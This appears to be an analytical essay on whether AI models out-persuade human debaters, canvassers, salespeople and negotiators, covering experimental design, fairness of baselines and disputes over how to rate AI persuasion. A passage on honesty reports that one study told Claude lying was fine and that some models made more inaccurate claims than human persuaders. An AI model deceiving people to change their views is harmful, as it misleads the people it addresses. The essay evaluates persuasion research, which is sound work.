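The coached debaters had about 25 practice conversations in total. Researchers picked the AI's instructions after comparing strategies in earlier experiments with tens of thousands of people, so the AI benefited from far more feedback than any of the humans could have collected alone.

The AI relied mainly on facts, but in 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the target's values or careful listening. AI was 6.0 points more persuasive than these persuaders, who did no better than people who relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a randomized test of which strategy works best for people.

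Tiredness is a less likely explanation for why the humans lost. Many of them held several conversations in a row, but the researchers found no sign that they became less persuasive as they went on.

### Choice of topic

Letting the debaters choose the topics gave them an advantage, compared with assigning topics at random. It may have helped the canvassers less, since they had to argue for positions that suited the debaters. It might even have helped the AI, if the debaters picked positions supported by plenty of good evidence.

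A fairer method would let each group choose half of the topics and have everyone argue for all of them. Researchers could then see whether people do better on the topics they chose. Free choice matters less for the replacement question, because a campaign's canvassers usually have to promote whatever the campaign supports.

### Notes, teams and help from AI

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that disabling copy and paste may have slowed the human persuaders. If the aim is to find the better arguer, people should at least be able to use their own notes, since an AI can draw on everything it learned in training.

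An organization considering replacing its staff with AI could instead let them use it. The Chinese lender gave each call entirely to a person or entirely to the AI, because it is hard for software to help a caller during a live conversation. Helping someone who is typing is much easier. A canvasser could read the AI's draft, remove a doubtful claim, and add a question about something the target had just said.

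None of the experiments in the table tested this combination. A person who sent every draft unchanged would do about as well as the AI, apart from the delay, so a useful test would measure whether human editing makes the drafts more or less persuasive. The coaching tool in the expert study doesn't answer this, because the debaters used it between contests.

Teams are another untested baseline. Three debaters could share a conversation, with one looking up facts, one writing and one checking. They would write faster than one person and make fewer mistakes, but they would cost three times as much.

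### The average person and the best one

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that claims of superhuman performance on tests of language understanding often lack good support. It recommends publishing each person's results so that readers can compare a machine with the best and worst humans as well as the average.

Researchers could also measure AI by how rare its level of skill is among people. The scale in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* starts at level 0, for tasks that nearly everyone can do. At level 5, about one person in *B*⁵ succeeds, where *B* is a number estimated from human test results. If *B* were 10, one person in ten would succeed at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3.

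The persuasion tournament selected roughly the top tenth of its 1,154 entrants, and the AI beat them, so it probably passed level 1 on a scale like this. Level 3 is much harder to test, because a tournament of that size would contain about one person at that level, and each entrant held too few conversations to identify that person reliably.

In a better search, researchers would first pick the people with the best results, then score each of them only on about 100 new conversations, so that luck in the first stage wouldn't affect the result.

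The main opinion results also average several AI models, including ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, so comparing the best human debater with the average AI would be unfair to the AI.

### What may hold the AI back

The AI in the opinion experiments had to follow one strategy, giving information, even with people who might have responded better to a story or a question. The researchers also didn't have it draft several replies and send the most promising one, a method that had made other models more persuasive.

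Newer models may be even more persuasive than those studied. Linch notes that academic studies lag well behind AI development and that practical and ethical limits make it hard to bring out a model's full persuasive ability in a laboratory.

Honesty is one such limit, and experiments have handled it in different ways. Schoenegger and colleagues told Claude that lying was fine. In the expert study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. A stricter test would penalize false claims by either side. This might reduce the AI's persuasiveness only slightly, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive and the AI could replace many false claims with true ones. The reduction might be larger on topics where true and relevant facts are scarce.

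These limits matter more when AI loses than when it wins. An AI that beats experts despite an inflexible strategy would probably win by more with a better one, but a loss may be due to the set-up. When language models conceded too much in debt negotiations, Wang and colleagues added separate modules to plan the negotiation and judge the model's decisions. Testing the plain model alone would be a poor guide to what a lender could achieve with a system built for the job.

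### Persuaders nobody has properly tested

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Each of these jobs involves skills that a ten-minute chat about a set policy doesn't require.

A good salesperson decides which customers are worth the effort and works out what each one will pay for. Employers also decide which salespeople to keep by how much they sell, which may identify persuasive people better than debating prizes do. Tannenbaum's website staff are the closest case so far, but they answered questions from shoppers who had opened a chat, which is easier than selling to someone who hasn't asked for anything.

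Professional negotiators have to find out what the other side is hiding, which o3 failed to do against the bot. The business students who tied with GPT-5 had just finished a negotiation course, and someone with 20 years of experience in labor disputes might have done better.

A politician's standing with voters can make them more persuasive. A voter may accept an argument for a tax rise from a leader they have supported for years and reject it from a stranger. Equal conditions would remove this advantage, because the voter wouldn't know who was writing. Researchers would have to keep the advantage to find out whether an AI could replace the politician.

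The same applies to friends and doctors. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people can be unusually effective when they message someone they know. A researcher could test this by recruiting pairs of friends and randomly assigning one friend in each pair to talk either to the other or to an AI. Patients due for a vaccination could receive messages either from their own doctor or from an AI that identified itself as an AI.

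AI might be less persuasive than someone the audience already trusts, even if its arguments were better. A patient who has trusted the same doctor for ten years may need only one sentence of advice from that doctor to be persuaded.

### Experts in text, or persuasion as a whole

Linch accepts the result of the expert study but gives AI a much lower overall rating, on a scale with four levels:

1. the median person
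2. the median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
3. the best humans, such as top comedians at comedy
4. "genuinely superhuman", meaning clearly better than the best humans in several important ways

Linch's rating falls between the first and second levels. It is based more on AI's apparent lack of impact in the world than on the experiments, which suggest the top of that range or higher. Linch also thinks the fundraising experiment "overstates its own results substantially", because people gave away only fractions of a pound.

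Hackenburg and colleagues could reply that they make no claim about persuasion as a whole, and that they already describe the donations as low-stakes in their paper. They could also attribute AI's small impact to its limited reach, since they note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

Linch's overall impression also lacks a human baseline. Most professional persuaders have no visible effect on the world either. If a typical canvasser stopped working for a year, nobody could tell from the election results. So AI's lack of a visible effect doesn't show that it is worse than a typical canvasser. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

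Linch answers the point about reach well, arguing that getting attention is part of persuasion. A salesperson who argues brilliantly but never gets a meeting is a bad salesperson. Tadepalli similarly calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", since the targets have already agreed to listen. The human persuaders got the same willing audience, but it helped them less, because canvassers spend much of their working time getting strangers to stop and talk, a skill they didn't need in the experiment.

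The two positions are compatible, because AI can be better than professionals at one persuasive task and worse at others. Hackenburg and colleagues' claim has stronger evidence behind it, mainly because it is narrower. Linch's rating combines many abilities that nobody has measured in either AI or typical professionals. Two people who agreed about every experiment could still give AI different ratings if they weighted those abilities differently.

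A field trial could settle the disagreement for any one job. A charity could divide its contact list at random between a modern AI and its usual fundraisers, and let each work in its own way. After a year, it would compare the money each raised, net of costs, per person on the list, including everyone who never replied. If the AI raised more, Linch's rating would be too low for fundraising. If the fundraisers raised more, the charity could check whether they had persuaded more of the people they talked to or had got more people to talk.
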